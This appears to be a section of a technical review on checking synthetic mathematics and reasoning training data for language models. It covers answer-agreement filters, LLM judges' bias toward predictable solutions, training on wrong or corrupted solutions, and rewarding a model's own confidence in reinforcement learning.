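Agreement between samples is better evidence of a correct answer when the model's errors are more varied. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Two samples agree on the right answer with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and on the wrong one with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so about 31% of the problems that pass would have a wrong answer. If the errors were split evenly among four wrong answers, the figure would be 10%.

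Using more samples helps, but it takes more computation and discards more problems. In the example with one repeated mistake, requiring four samples to agree lowers the share of wrong answers to 16%, but only about one problem in six passes. Althoubi found that step-by-step reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike, which is a particular concern here because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model.

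A later stage of the same pipeline could increase the share of wrong answers. After removing duplicates, Manem and colleagues had a weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempt the remaining 16,281 problems. To select hard problems, they kept the 9,211 on which it didn't match DeepSeek-R1's answer. But the weaker model will usually fail to match a wrong answer from DeepSeek-R1, even if it solves the problem. If 3% of the answers were wrong before this step and nearly all of those problems were kept, about 5.3% would be wrong afterwards.

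The resulting data was still useful. Adding 500 of the problems to an existing set of 817 raised a model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 71.50 to 73.32. That comparison doesn't show how much the agreement filter contributed.

### Asking a model whether a problem can be solved

Some synthetic problems have no solution, for example because they leave out a necessary number. Developers can ask a model to identify these before generating solutions. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on 500 human-written problems from the MATH benchmark. It rejected 151 (30%), though all should be solvable. The rejection rate rose from 14% for the easiest problems to 49% for the hardest.

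The filter used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which solves about 84% of MATH problems, so it must have rejected many problems that the model could have solved. A model can apparently misclassify difficult problems as impossible, so this filter, like a perplexity limit, can remove hard problems.

Seegmiller and colleagues also compared several filters by training the same model on the data each one kept. They started with 150,000 synthetic problems, each with three solutions. The table gives the model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, first after training on all the problems that passed each filter, then after training on 45,000 problems per filter. In the second row, a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) chose among the three solutions.

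| Filter | Problems kept | GSM8K / MATH, all kept | GSM8K / MATH, 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 82.9 / 56.4 | 82.9 / 56.4 |
| Judged solvable, highest-rated solution | 70,000 | 84.5 / 57.9 | 82.9 / 56.3 |
| Judged solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 84.1 / 58.2 | 83.2 / 55.6 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 84.5 / 59.4 | 82.0 / 56.1 |
| No filter, first solution | 150,000 | 84.8 / 61.1 | 83.4 / 55.8 |
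| No filter, majority answer if there is one | 150,000 | 86.4 / 60.9 | 83.0 / 56.6 |

No filter that removed problems did better than keeping them all. Adding back the 60,000 problems on which all three answers differed raised accuracy on both benchmarks, although many of those solutions were probably wrong. When the sets compared had 45,000 problems each, their average scores were within 0.7 points of one another, a difference that could easily be noise. The strictest filter removed 70% of the problems without clearly improving the scores.

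Every model trained for five passes over its data, so models given more problems also received more training. This favors the larger sets in the comparison, but it is how a developer would normally use a larger set. Seegmiller and colleagues didn't test a perplexity filter.

Checking can matter more in other kinds of training. *S³-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that looks up information and answers questions step by step. The model did worse when trained on unverified synthetic questions than when trained on verified questions. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards the model for matching the stored answer, so a wrong stored answer trains the model to reject correct answers.

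### Judges that prefer predictable solutions

Another option is to have a model judge whether each solution is correct. This needs no answer key and could in principle catch the faulty steps that answer matching misses. But model judges tend to approve solutions that they find predictable. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* examines this tendency in mathematics.

The paper's benchmark starts with problems from MATH and solutions by Qwen2, LLaMA3.1 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each set of three solutions answers the same problem and reaches the same final answer, so if a judge approves one and rejects another, the difference must come from the steps or the wording. Each model contributed 630 solutions, half right and half wrong. The researchers also had a larger model rate the solutions and removed any on which its verdict differed from the answer key.

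Their balance indicator compares two kinds of mistake:

$$\text{BI} = \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. A positive BI means the judge is too lenient, and a negative BI means it is too harsh. For example, Qwen2 accepted 72.4% of its own wrong solutions and rejected 6.3% of its own correct ones, for a BI of 66 percentage points.

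A BI of zero doesn't mean a judge is accurate, since a coin flip would also score about zero. When half the solutions are right, BI depends only on how often the judge marks a solution as right. Qwen2's BI of 66 points then corresponds to marking 83% of its own solutions as right.

| Judge | LLaMA3.1's solutions | Mistral's solutions | Qwen2's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 34.6 | 2.5 | 66.0 |
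| LLaMA3.1-8B | 17.8 | −30.5 | 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

The paper concludes that each model is more lenient toward its own solutions, but the pattern is clear only for Qwen2. LLaMA3.1 treated its own solutions and Qwen2's almost identically, and Mistral approved nearly everything.

The researchers tested whether predictability explains these differences by sorting solutions into ten groups by their perplexity under the judge and calculating BI for each group. BI fell as perplexity rose for all three judges ($p < 0.05$ for each). BI measures errors on right and wrong solutions separately, so the trend isn't simply due to low-perplexity solutions being right more often. However, a trend across ten groups doesn't show how strongly perplexity affects any one verdict. Wrong solutions with low perplexity may also contain subtler mistakes.

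The link between a judge's preference and perplexity looks moderate when each comparison is a separate data point. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models act as judges, choosing between two answers to multiple-choice questions in different languages. A judge's preference for an answer correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge also favored English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same, so a preference for familiar text isn't its only bias.

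### Training judges against the preference

*Rectify Evaluation Preference* proposes a remedy that uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge writes several critiques of a solution, and each critique earns a reward if its verdict is right. If the solution is wrong, a critique also earns a reward for finding the first faulty step. GRPO then makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

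The new version multiplies each adjustment by a weight. If a critique calls the solution right, the weight is the solution's perplexity divided by the average solution perplexity among critiques with that verdict. If it calls the solution wrong, the weight is the average for that verdict divided by the solution's perplexity. For example, if both averages are 1.5 and a solution has a perplexity of 1.2, a critique that calls it wrong gets a weight of 1.25, and one that calls it right gets 0.8. The judge therefore learns more from verdicts that go against its preference, whether or not they are correct. A second change gives right and wrong solutions equal influence on training.

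The table gives accuracy on the benchmark, with the average size of BI in parentheses. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that leaves out two normalization steps.

| Judge | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 64.7% (34.4) | 74.8% (35.2) | 77.1% (29.6) | 79.8% (17.1) |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 64.1% (21.7) | 75.6% (36.6) | 76.7% (32.0) | 77.9% (16.8) |
| Mistral-7B | 52.4% (84.7) | 68.4% (32.7) | 66.9% (40.6) | 68.8% (24.7) |

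Ordinary GRPO made the judges much more accurate but also too harsh. Qwen2's BI on its own solutions went from 66 to −23. The new method brought it to −10 and improved accuracy further, though for Mistral the gain over GRPO was only 0.4 points. In an ablation with Qwen2, the perplexity weights without the second change gave 78.5%, so they account for most of the gain. On a separate test of finding the first mistake, the new method did best in 11 of 15 comparisons.

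The remedy has limits as a way to check synthetic data. It required 5,760 training solutions with known verdicts, so it still needs an answer key. Even the best judge gave the wrong verdict on a fifth of the solutions, and all the judges are small by current standards. The researchers also chose which version of each model to report by its performance on the two benchmarks, which probably makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

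### Why a judge isn't an independent check

The errors that pass a perplexity filter are the predictable ones, which judges are also most likely to approve, so adding a judge may not catch them.

Suppose half of the wrong solutions in a dataset have high perplexity, and the filter removes them. A judge approves 70% of the wrong solutions with low perplexity and 30% of those with high perplexity, or 50% overall. If the two checks were independent, 25% of the original errors would survive both. Instead, 35% survive, because the filter leaves only the errors that the judge is worst at detecting. Both checks are also biased against correct solutions with unusual wording.

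For the same reason, high ratings from a judge aren't good evidence that a perplexity filter works. The judge could rate the texts that the filter kept above those it discarded even if errors were equally common in both groups. Using a different model as the judge may not solve this, since models trained on similar text will often assign high probability to the same wording.

A classifier trained on a judge's ratings can inherit any preference the judge has for predictable text. Manoj and colleagues follow their perplexity filter with a quality classifier trained on about 384,000 texts that Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash had labeled, and they report that it is 98.9% accurate. If Gemini also labeled the test texts, this figure measures agreement with Gemini, and reproducing any such preference would count as correct.

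Judges can be unreliable even when one of their options is correct. In a separate experiment, Moshkov and colleagues gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B summaries of 2 to 16 solutions to a problem, always including at least one right and one wrong, and asked it to pick one. They discarded roughly 43% of about a million choices because the model had picked a wrong solution.

A check is more independent if it doesn't depend on how the solution reads. In OpenMathReasoning, a model compares final answers, which is a much narrower task than judging whole solutions and gives fluent reasoning less chance to influence the result. For code, Ji and colleagues run each program on test cases, so its perplexity has no effect on whether it passes.

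## Training on familiar solutions with wrong final answers

How much a model improves by training on a solution is a separate property from whether the solution is correct, and perplexity could predict one without predicting the other. Developers check synthetic solutions for correctness because they expect a model to learn more from correct ones. There is fairly good evidence that models learn better from correct solutions written in a style that is predictable to them, but much weaker evidence that a predictable style can make up for wrong reasoning.

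### Learning from a familiar style

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) started this line of work with *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, on 1,000 problems at a time, with solutions written by people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The table gives accuracy on new problems of the same kind.

| Training solutions | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH algebra | Llama2, GSM8K | Llama2, MATH algebra |
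|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% |
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 36.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 42.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 58.6% | 27.7% | 43.3% | 13.7% |

Training on human solutions barely helped, while training on model-written ones helped a good deal, especially for Mistral. Before training, both models had much lower perplexity on the model-written solutions. Ren and colleagues call such text familiar and argue that familiarity is one reason training on it works better.

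GPT-4's solutions are also more detailed than the human ones, but the extra detail doesn't seem to be what helped. Asking GPT-4 for even more detailed steps lengthened its algebra solutions from about 330 tokens to 450, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

The researchers then tried to vary perplexity while keeping the content the same. They had GPT-4 and Claude reword their own answers, and compared training on low-perplexity and high-perplexity versions. The low-perplexity version led to better results in all 12 comparisons. For example, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on a version of GPT-4's algebra solutions with a perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1% after training on one with a perplexity of 4.66.

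But this comparison may not isolate the effect of perplexity. Training on Claude's low-perplexity versions gave the same accuracy as training on its original answers in all six cases, so the low-perplexity versions were apparently the originals and the others were rewordings. Rewording can make an explanation clumsier or introduce mistakes, which would also make it less useful for training.

Training on the most familiar text didn't always give the best results. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with written explanations, Mistral scored 58.6% after training on its own correct answers and 68.0% after training on human ones. Many of its correct answers rested on unsound reasoning. In another test, GPT-4 corrected Mistral's answers while changing as little as possible. The corrected answers had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.81 for answers GPT-4 wrote itself, but accuracy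 after training on the two sets differed by less than five points on each of five tasks, and neither set was better on all of them. Ren and colleagues conclude that a good training response should be both familiar and accurate.

### Human solutions against right and wrong model-written ones

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, question whether training solutions need to be accurate. They compared training on human solutions with training on two sets of solutions by a stronger model, one with only right final answers and one with only wrong ones. The stronger model, or teacher, was usually Gemma-2-27B-IT. The students were base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

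The teacher wrote 64 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.8, and a program checked the final answers. For each problem, the researchers then picked one right and one wrong solution at random, where these existed. For MATH, this gave 5,809 right solutions and 6,076 wrong ones, compared with 7,500 human solutions. For GSM8K, the teacher produced wrong solutions to only 594 problems, so the researchers cut the other sets to the same size. They used 354 solutions per set for MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems.

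The matching is imperfect because a problem enters the wrong set only if the teacher failed on it at least once, so that set tends to contain harder problems. For GSM8K, the right solutions were sampled at random from 6,913, most of which were probably for easier problems.

Each figure in the next table is the highest accuracy that the student reached during training.

| Benchmark | Student | Human solutions | Right model solutions | Wrong model solutions |
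|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | none available | 36% | 16% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | none available | 38% | 21% |
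| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | none available | 34% | 18% |

In all seven comparisons in the table, models did better after training on the teacher's wrong solutions than after training on human ones. The exceptions, which are not in the table, are Qwen's results in mathematics, where it was already strong. On MATH, Qwen solved 53% of the problems before training, 56% after training on human solutions and 53% after training on the teacher's wrong ones.

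Some of these gains are small. Over five training runs, Gemma-2-2B averaged 16.2% on MATH after training on human solutions, 18.3% after wrong ones and 22.3% after right ones, so the order doesn't depend on a single run. But the test has only 500 problems, so the two-point gap between human and wrong solutions is about ten problems. Llama's result on MATH is less certain. Chandra and colleagues report both highest and average scores, and Llama's average was lower after wrong solutions (15%) than after human ones (17%).

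Comparing right and wrong model-written solutions is a better test of the effect of correctness, because the same teacher wrote both. Every student scored higher on MBPP when trained on right solutions, and so did Gemma on MATH. In the other three mathematics comparisons, students trained on wrong solutions scored one or two points higher, which could be due to the harder problems in the wrong set or to chance.

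Correctness mattered most on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 50, 42, 63 and 86 and a target of 57, one solution is (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. A wrong solution from the teacher ended with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. The researchers kept a wrong solution only if it followed the rules.

The untrained student models solved none of the puzzles without worked examples, and between 6% and 16% with four examples in the prompt. Training on failed attempts raised this to between 16% and 21%, perhaps because the models learned how to lay out a search. Training on correct solutions raised it to between 34% and 38%.

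### Rewording the human solutions

Chandra and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions work better because they are closer to what the student would write itself. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT reword the human solutions in its own style, keeping the logical steps and final answer. On MATH, the reworded solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B scored lower after training on Gemma-2-27B-IT's own solutions, whether correct (34%) or wrong (32%). On MBPP, rewording the human programs added 5 to 18 points.

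These are useful gains, but it isn't clear that closeness caused them. The reworded mathematics solutions had a perplexity of 3.873, compared with 3.996 for the originals. A drop of 3% seems too small to explain a gain of seven points.

Format is another possible cause. In Chandra and colleagues' printed example, the reworded solution ends with "Final Answer: The final answer is" and the result, which is the format specified in the test prompt. The human solution has no such line. Training on this line could help a student model finish its answers in a form that the grading program can parse.

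The line would also lower perplexity, because the prompt contains most of it. Suppose a 200-token solution has a perplexity of 3.996. Adding ten tokens that the model predicts with probability 0.99 each would reduce it to about 3.74, a larger drop than the researchers measured. The reworded reasoning may therefore have been no more predictable than the original.

### Solutions with invented formulas

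Chandra and colleagues also asked the teacher for solutions in which every step used made-up formulas. One problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The corrupted solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26.

They mixed these with correct solutions in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture. They measured closeness by the training loss (log-perplexity) at the start of fine-tuning.

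| Training set | Accuracy on MATH | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Right model solutions | 23% | 0.57 |
| Wrong model solutions | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% corrupted | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% corrupted | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% corrupted | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% corrupted | 8% | 0.59 |

All six model-written sets have nearly the same starting loss, but accuracy after training on them ranges from 8% to 23%. A perplexity filter could barely have separated the correct solutions from the corrupted ones. The student scored 12% before training and did worse after training only on corrupted solutions.

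This is the most informative experiment in the paper, and it is hard to reconcile with the subtitle, *When Distribution Matters More Than Correctness in Reasoning Tasks*. Training on familiar text was harmful when the reasoning was bad enough. Some corruption was tolerable, since training on the mixture with 25% corrupted solutions still scored a point higher than training on the human solutions, but it scored five points lower than training on the uncorrupted ones.

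### Why wrong solutions might help

The same teacher wrote the corrupted solutions and the others, and was prompted to end both with the same closing line. A familiar style, a strong teacher and the expected format are therefore not enough to produce a gain when the reasoning is nonsense, though any of them could still explain part of the advantage over human solutions.

Format probably explains some of the advantage of wrong solutions over human ones. With four worked examples in the prompt and no training, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH and Llama 19%, the same as after training on human solutions. The models apparently learned nothing from the human solutions that they couldn't get from four examples, so those solutions were an easy baseline to beat. On GSM8K, however, Llama scored 39% with four examples and 59% after training on wrong solutions, a difference that seems large to attribute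 to format.

The strength of the teacher matters too. When the students trained on their own wrong solutions, most of the advantage disappeared. Gemma-2-2B scored 15% on MATH, compared with 17% after training on human solutions. Llama scored 20% compared with 19%, and Qwen scored 54% compared with 56%. The Gemma runs may have used different training settings, under which human solutions gave only 14%. A model's own solutions should be about as familiar to it as text can be, so familiarity alone doesn't explain why the teacher's wrong solutions worked.

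Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison while building *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Nvidia's dataset of 14 million mathematics solutions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B either on its own solutions or on those of the larger Llama-3.1-405B, using the same questions, the same number of solutions to each question, and only solutions with right final answers. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems was 30.1% after training on the model's own solutions and 37.9% after training on the larger model's. They suspect that the smaller model more often reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

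None of these controls rules out the possibility that wrong solutions help because most of their steps are valid. Chandra and colleagues give an example in which a student must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The teacher's wrong solution splits the problem into the right cases, but in two of them it counts six ways to choose two courses from three, when there are only three, so it gets 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 instead of 9. A solution from the set with correct final answers reaches 9 by counting the same case three times, so the wrong solution is probably the better one to learn from.

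They inspected ten right and ten wrong solutions from this teacher. Six of the wrong solutions had only minor problems, and four of the right ones had faulty reasoning. For solutions by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the counts were seven and two. These samples are small, and the researchers didn't test whether the share of valid steps predicts how much a student learns. Still, the steady decline as they added corrupted solutions fits this explanation better than one based on closeness.

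Nobody seems to have varied closeness while keeping the teacher, the format and the quality of the reasoning fixed. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that training loss and perplexity measure closeness only indirectly.

### Perplexity measured against the model's own style

Even if familiarity helps, ordinary perplexity may measure it poorly. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) point out in *Efficiently Selecting Response Generation Strategies for Synthetic Data Construction by Self-Aligned Perplexity* that some styles have low perplexity even though the model would rarely write in them.

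When GPT-4o was prompted to write repetitive answers to ECQA questions, those answers had a perplexity of 4.94 under Mistral-7B, compared with 5.55 for its normal answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the figures were 4.55 and 6.28. Repetition is easy to predict once it has begun. A model answering freely would rarely begin it, but that low probability has little effect on an average over all the tokens.

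Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, measures how predictable a response is after the model has seen examples of its own writing. They use it to choose a strategy for generating training data, where a strategy is a combination of a teacher and a prompt:

1. Take 50 training questions and have each strategy produce a response to each one.
2. Have the target model answer the questions itself, and keep its correct answers.
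3. To score a response, put two of these answers in the prompt, taken from other questions, and tell the model to follow their style. Then compute the response's perplexity.
4. Average the scores for each strategy, and use the strategy with the lowest average to generate the full training set.

For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, with the model's own answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ as examples, the score is

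$$\text{self-aligned perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(y_k \mid c_1, c_2, x, y_1 \dots y_{k-1})\right)$$

The only difference from ordinary perplexity is the added context, but this can change the ranking. When Ren and colleagues put one of GPT-4o's normal ECQA answers in the prompt, the perplexity of its other normal answers fell from 5.55 to 4.77, while that of the repetitive answers rose from 4.94 to 5.62. An example can therefore lower the perplexity of answers in its own style and raise that of answers in another. The result doesn't show which style is closer to Mistral's, since GPT-4o wrote the example.

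An earlier version of the paper, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), compares the scores with results after training. For Mistral on GSM8K, Claude's solutions had lower ordinary perplexity than GPT-4o's step-by-step solutions (1.96 versus 2.09), but training on the step-by-step solutions led to higher accuracy (62.7% versus 59.2%). Self-aligned perplexity ranked them correctly, with 2.26 for the step-by-step solutions and 2.45 for Claude's. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often self-aligned perplexity helps.

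The main experiments cover three target models, 17 general tasks and six tasks from PlanBench, a harder test of planning. Ren and colleagues checked the teachers' answers and allowed up to three attempts at each, so the experiments mostly compare ways of writing correct responses. The table gives accuracy after training on the chosen strategy's data. The correlations compare each score's ranking of the strategies with their ranking after training, giving more weight to tasks where the choice of strategy matters more. IFD (Instruction Following Difficulty) is a modified perplexity score designed to find challenging training examples.

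| Way of choosing a strategy | General tasks | Rank correlation | PlanBench | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six main strategies | 63.0% | | 39.7% | |
| Always use Claude | 63.6% | | 46.4% | |
| IFD | 62.9% | 0.191 | 46.9% | 0.386 |
| Ordinary perplexity | 63.8% | 0.301 | 42.5% | 0.198 |
| Self-aligned perplexity | 64.2% | 0.324 | 45.0% | 0.241 |
| Best strategy every time | 65.1% | | 49.9% | |

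Both kinds of perplexity predict training value only weakly. On the general tasks, choosing a strategy by ordinary perplexity gained about 40% of the possible improvement over an average strategy, and choosing by self-aligned perplexity gained about 56%. Nearly all the difference came from Mistral. The two measures were level for Llama3 and 0.1 points apart for Qwen2.5. Self-aligned perplexity had a larger advantage, 1.8 points, on the ten combinations of model and task where the strategies differed most.

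On PlanBench, both did worse than always using Claude, and IFD did best. Familiarity may be less useful when a model has a lot to learn, though this is speculation. On the general tasks, IFD did worse than an average strategy.

### How many errors fine-tuning can tolerate

If fine-tuning can tolerate errors, filtering them out may not be worth the effort. Toshniwal and colleagues tested this on 128,000 solutions that all had the right final answer, using model judges or a reward model to remove those with faulty reasoning. The filters discarded between 6% and 12% of the data. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 43.6% without a filter and between 43.0% and 43.8% with one. However, the filters were imprecise, since only about 60% of the 20 rejected solutions that the researchers read were wrong.

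They therefore also added bad solutions on purpose, until these made up 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the training set. The bad solutions either had wrong final answers or were correct solutions attached to the wrong questions. With at least 256,000 examples, up to 20% of either kind did little or no harm, and the student still did well with 40% mismatched solutions.

Mismatched solutions may be fairly harmless because the model doesn't learn any particular mistake from them, as with the random errors in Krestnikov's experiments. A single misconception repeated in a fifth of the dataset could do more harm.

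The size of the dataset also matters. These experiments used at most 6,500 distinct questions, so 256,000 examples contain about 39 solutions per question. If 20% are wrong, an average question has about 31 right solutions and 8 wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues' experiment had one solution for each of a few thousand problems, and corrupting 25% of the solutions lowered the score by five points. The type of error differed too, since wrong solutions by a 405-billion-parameter model probably contain many valid steps.

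Ordinary errors can also do little harm in smaller datasets. The earlier version of Ren, Chen and Liu's paper reports a test that used 1,000 algebra solutions from an older version of GPT-4, 17.5% of them wrong. Mistral scored 30.1% after training on all the solutions and 29.3% after training on only the correct ones. It also scored 29.3% when the wrong solutions were replaced with reworded human ones.

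Toshniwal and colleagues found that the variety of questions mattered far more than filtering. With the number of examples fixed at 256,000, increasing the number of distinct questions from 1,000 to 6,500 raised accuracy by 10.5 points. A filter that removes a few bad solutions could therefore do more harm than good if it also removes all the solutions to some questions.

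## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

In 2025, several research groups went beyond filtering existing texts by perplexity and used a model's own confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that training made the model's solutions more predictable. This method needs no answer key and often raised accuracy about as much as training with one. But accuracy usually fell again if training continued, and some models ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

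### Entropy as expected log-perplexity

Suppose a model writes many solutions to one problem, producing each solution $s$ with probability $p(s)$. The average of $-\log p(s)$ over these samples is the model's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$$

If every solution has $n$ tokens, $H/n$ is the expected log-perplexity of the model's own output. A reward of $\log p(s)$ therefore averages $-H$, so the average can rise only if the entropy $H$ falls. Entropy is low when a model nearly always writes the same solution, whether or not the solution is correct.

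Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that the distribution that best balances a reward $r(s)$ against this penalty is proportional to $p(s)\exp(r(s)/\beta)$, where $p$ is the starting model. If the reward is the starting model's $\log p(s)$, this expression becomes $p(s)^{1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1/3$, training raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales, as power sampling does.

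Take a problem with two possible answers, where the right one has a probability of 0.6. After training, its probability is

$$\frac{0.6^4}{0.6^4+0.4^4} = \frac{0.1296}{0.1552} \approx 0.84$$

If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.4 instead, its probability falls to about 0.16. Entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.45 in both cases, so the reward rises by the same amount whether the model gets better or worse.

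Accuracy on a benchmark can still rise. If the right answer starts with probability 0.6 on 60 problems and 0.4 on another 40, average accuracy goes from 52% to 57%. With further sharpening it approaches 60%, the score a majority vote over many samples from the starting model would get.

Sharpening a choice between two answers helps only if the right answer is already the more likely one. With more answers, a right answer in second place can at first gain probability from less likely ones. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.35, the leading wrong answer has 0.4, and 25 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the right answer to 0.43, but using the fourth power instead gives 0.37, and the eighth power gives 0.26. Sharpening alone can therefore make accuracy rise and then fall.

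### Gains without an answer key

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low average token entropy. If $P_k(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $k$, the reward is

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_j P_k(j)\log P_k(j)$$

The inner sum is the expected log-probability of the next token, so this reward is close to minus log-perplexity.

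The experiments used six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that already followed instructions. Except on GSM8K, the models trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AMC is a set of 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
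| None (before training) | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Correct answer format | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Low token entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

Random rewards produced about a third of the gain that came from rewarding low entropy, so some of the improvement had nothing to do with confidence. But format doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons across the six models and five benchmarks. The entropy reward's lead over the majority-answer reward comes entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems.

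Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues compared confidence rewards with rewards based on an answer key in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025). One confidence reward was the total log-probability of the solution, $\log p(s)$, and another was the negative of the sum of its token entropies. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and a related model on 25,000 programming problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO.

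| Reward | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Total log-probability | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Low token entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| Answer key, GRPO | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Answer key, RLOO | 43.9% | 27.5% |

These are large gains, and the confidence rewards come within about two points of the best answer-key result. But Agarwal and colleagues stopped each run early using a validation set, so the table wouldn't show any later decline.

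The same method barely worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training with an answer key raised its mathematics average from 19.6% to 25.6%, while the two confidence rewards raised it to only 19.9% and 20.5%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the model's confidence is unreliable because it is weaker at mathematics, which would fit the stronger link between probability and correctness in more accurate models. The two models had fairly close starting averages, but Qwen also gained much more from training with an answer key, so its starting score probably understated its ability. Confidence rewards didn't improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that required predicting an individual's values, where it stayed at about 66%.

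Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a reward called self-certainty. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,P_k(j)\big)$$

This is DeepConf's confidence score applied to the whole vocabulary, minus a constant that makes it zero when all tokens are equally likely. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 problems from MATH and tested them on mathematics and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

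| Model | MATH500: before | Self-certainty | Answer key | LiveCodeBench: before | Self-certainty | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 5.6% |
| 3B | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| 7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 2.6% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| 14B | 67.4% | 77.0% | 75.8% | 22.0% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

Rewarding matches with the answer key worked slightly better in mathematics for the two smaller models, but rewarding self-certainty carried over better to programming. Before training, the smallest model mostly wrote repetitive nonsense when given prompts in a chat format, so its jump from 9% to 53% doesn't measure new mathematical ability.

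A related method rewards a model when its solutions agree in meaning, instead of rewarding confidence in particular tokens. Differently worded solutions with the same answer count together, as in a majority vote. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, to lower its semantic entropy, raised its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

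### What happens when training continues

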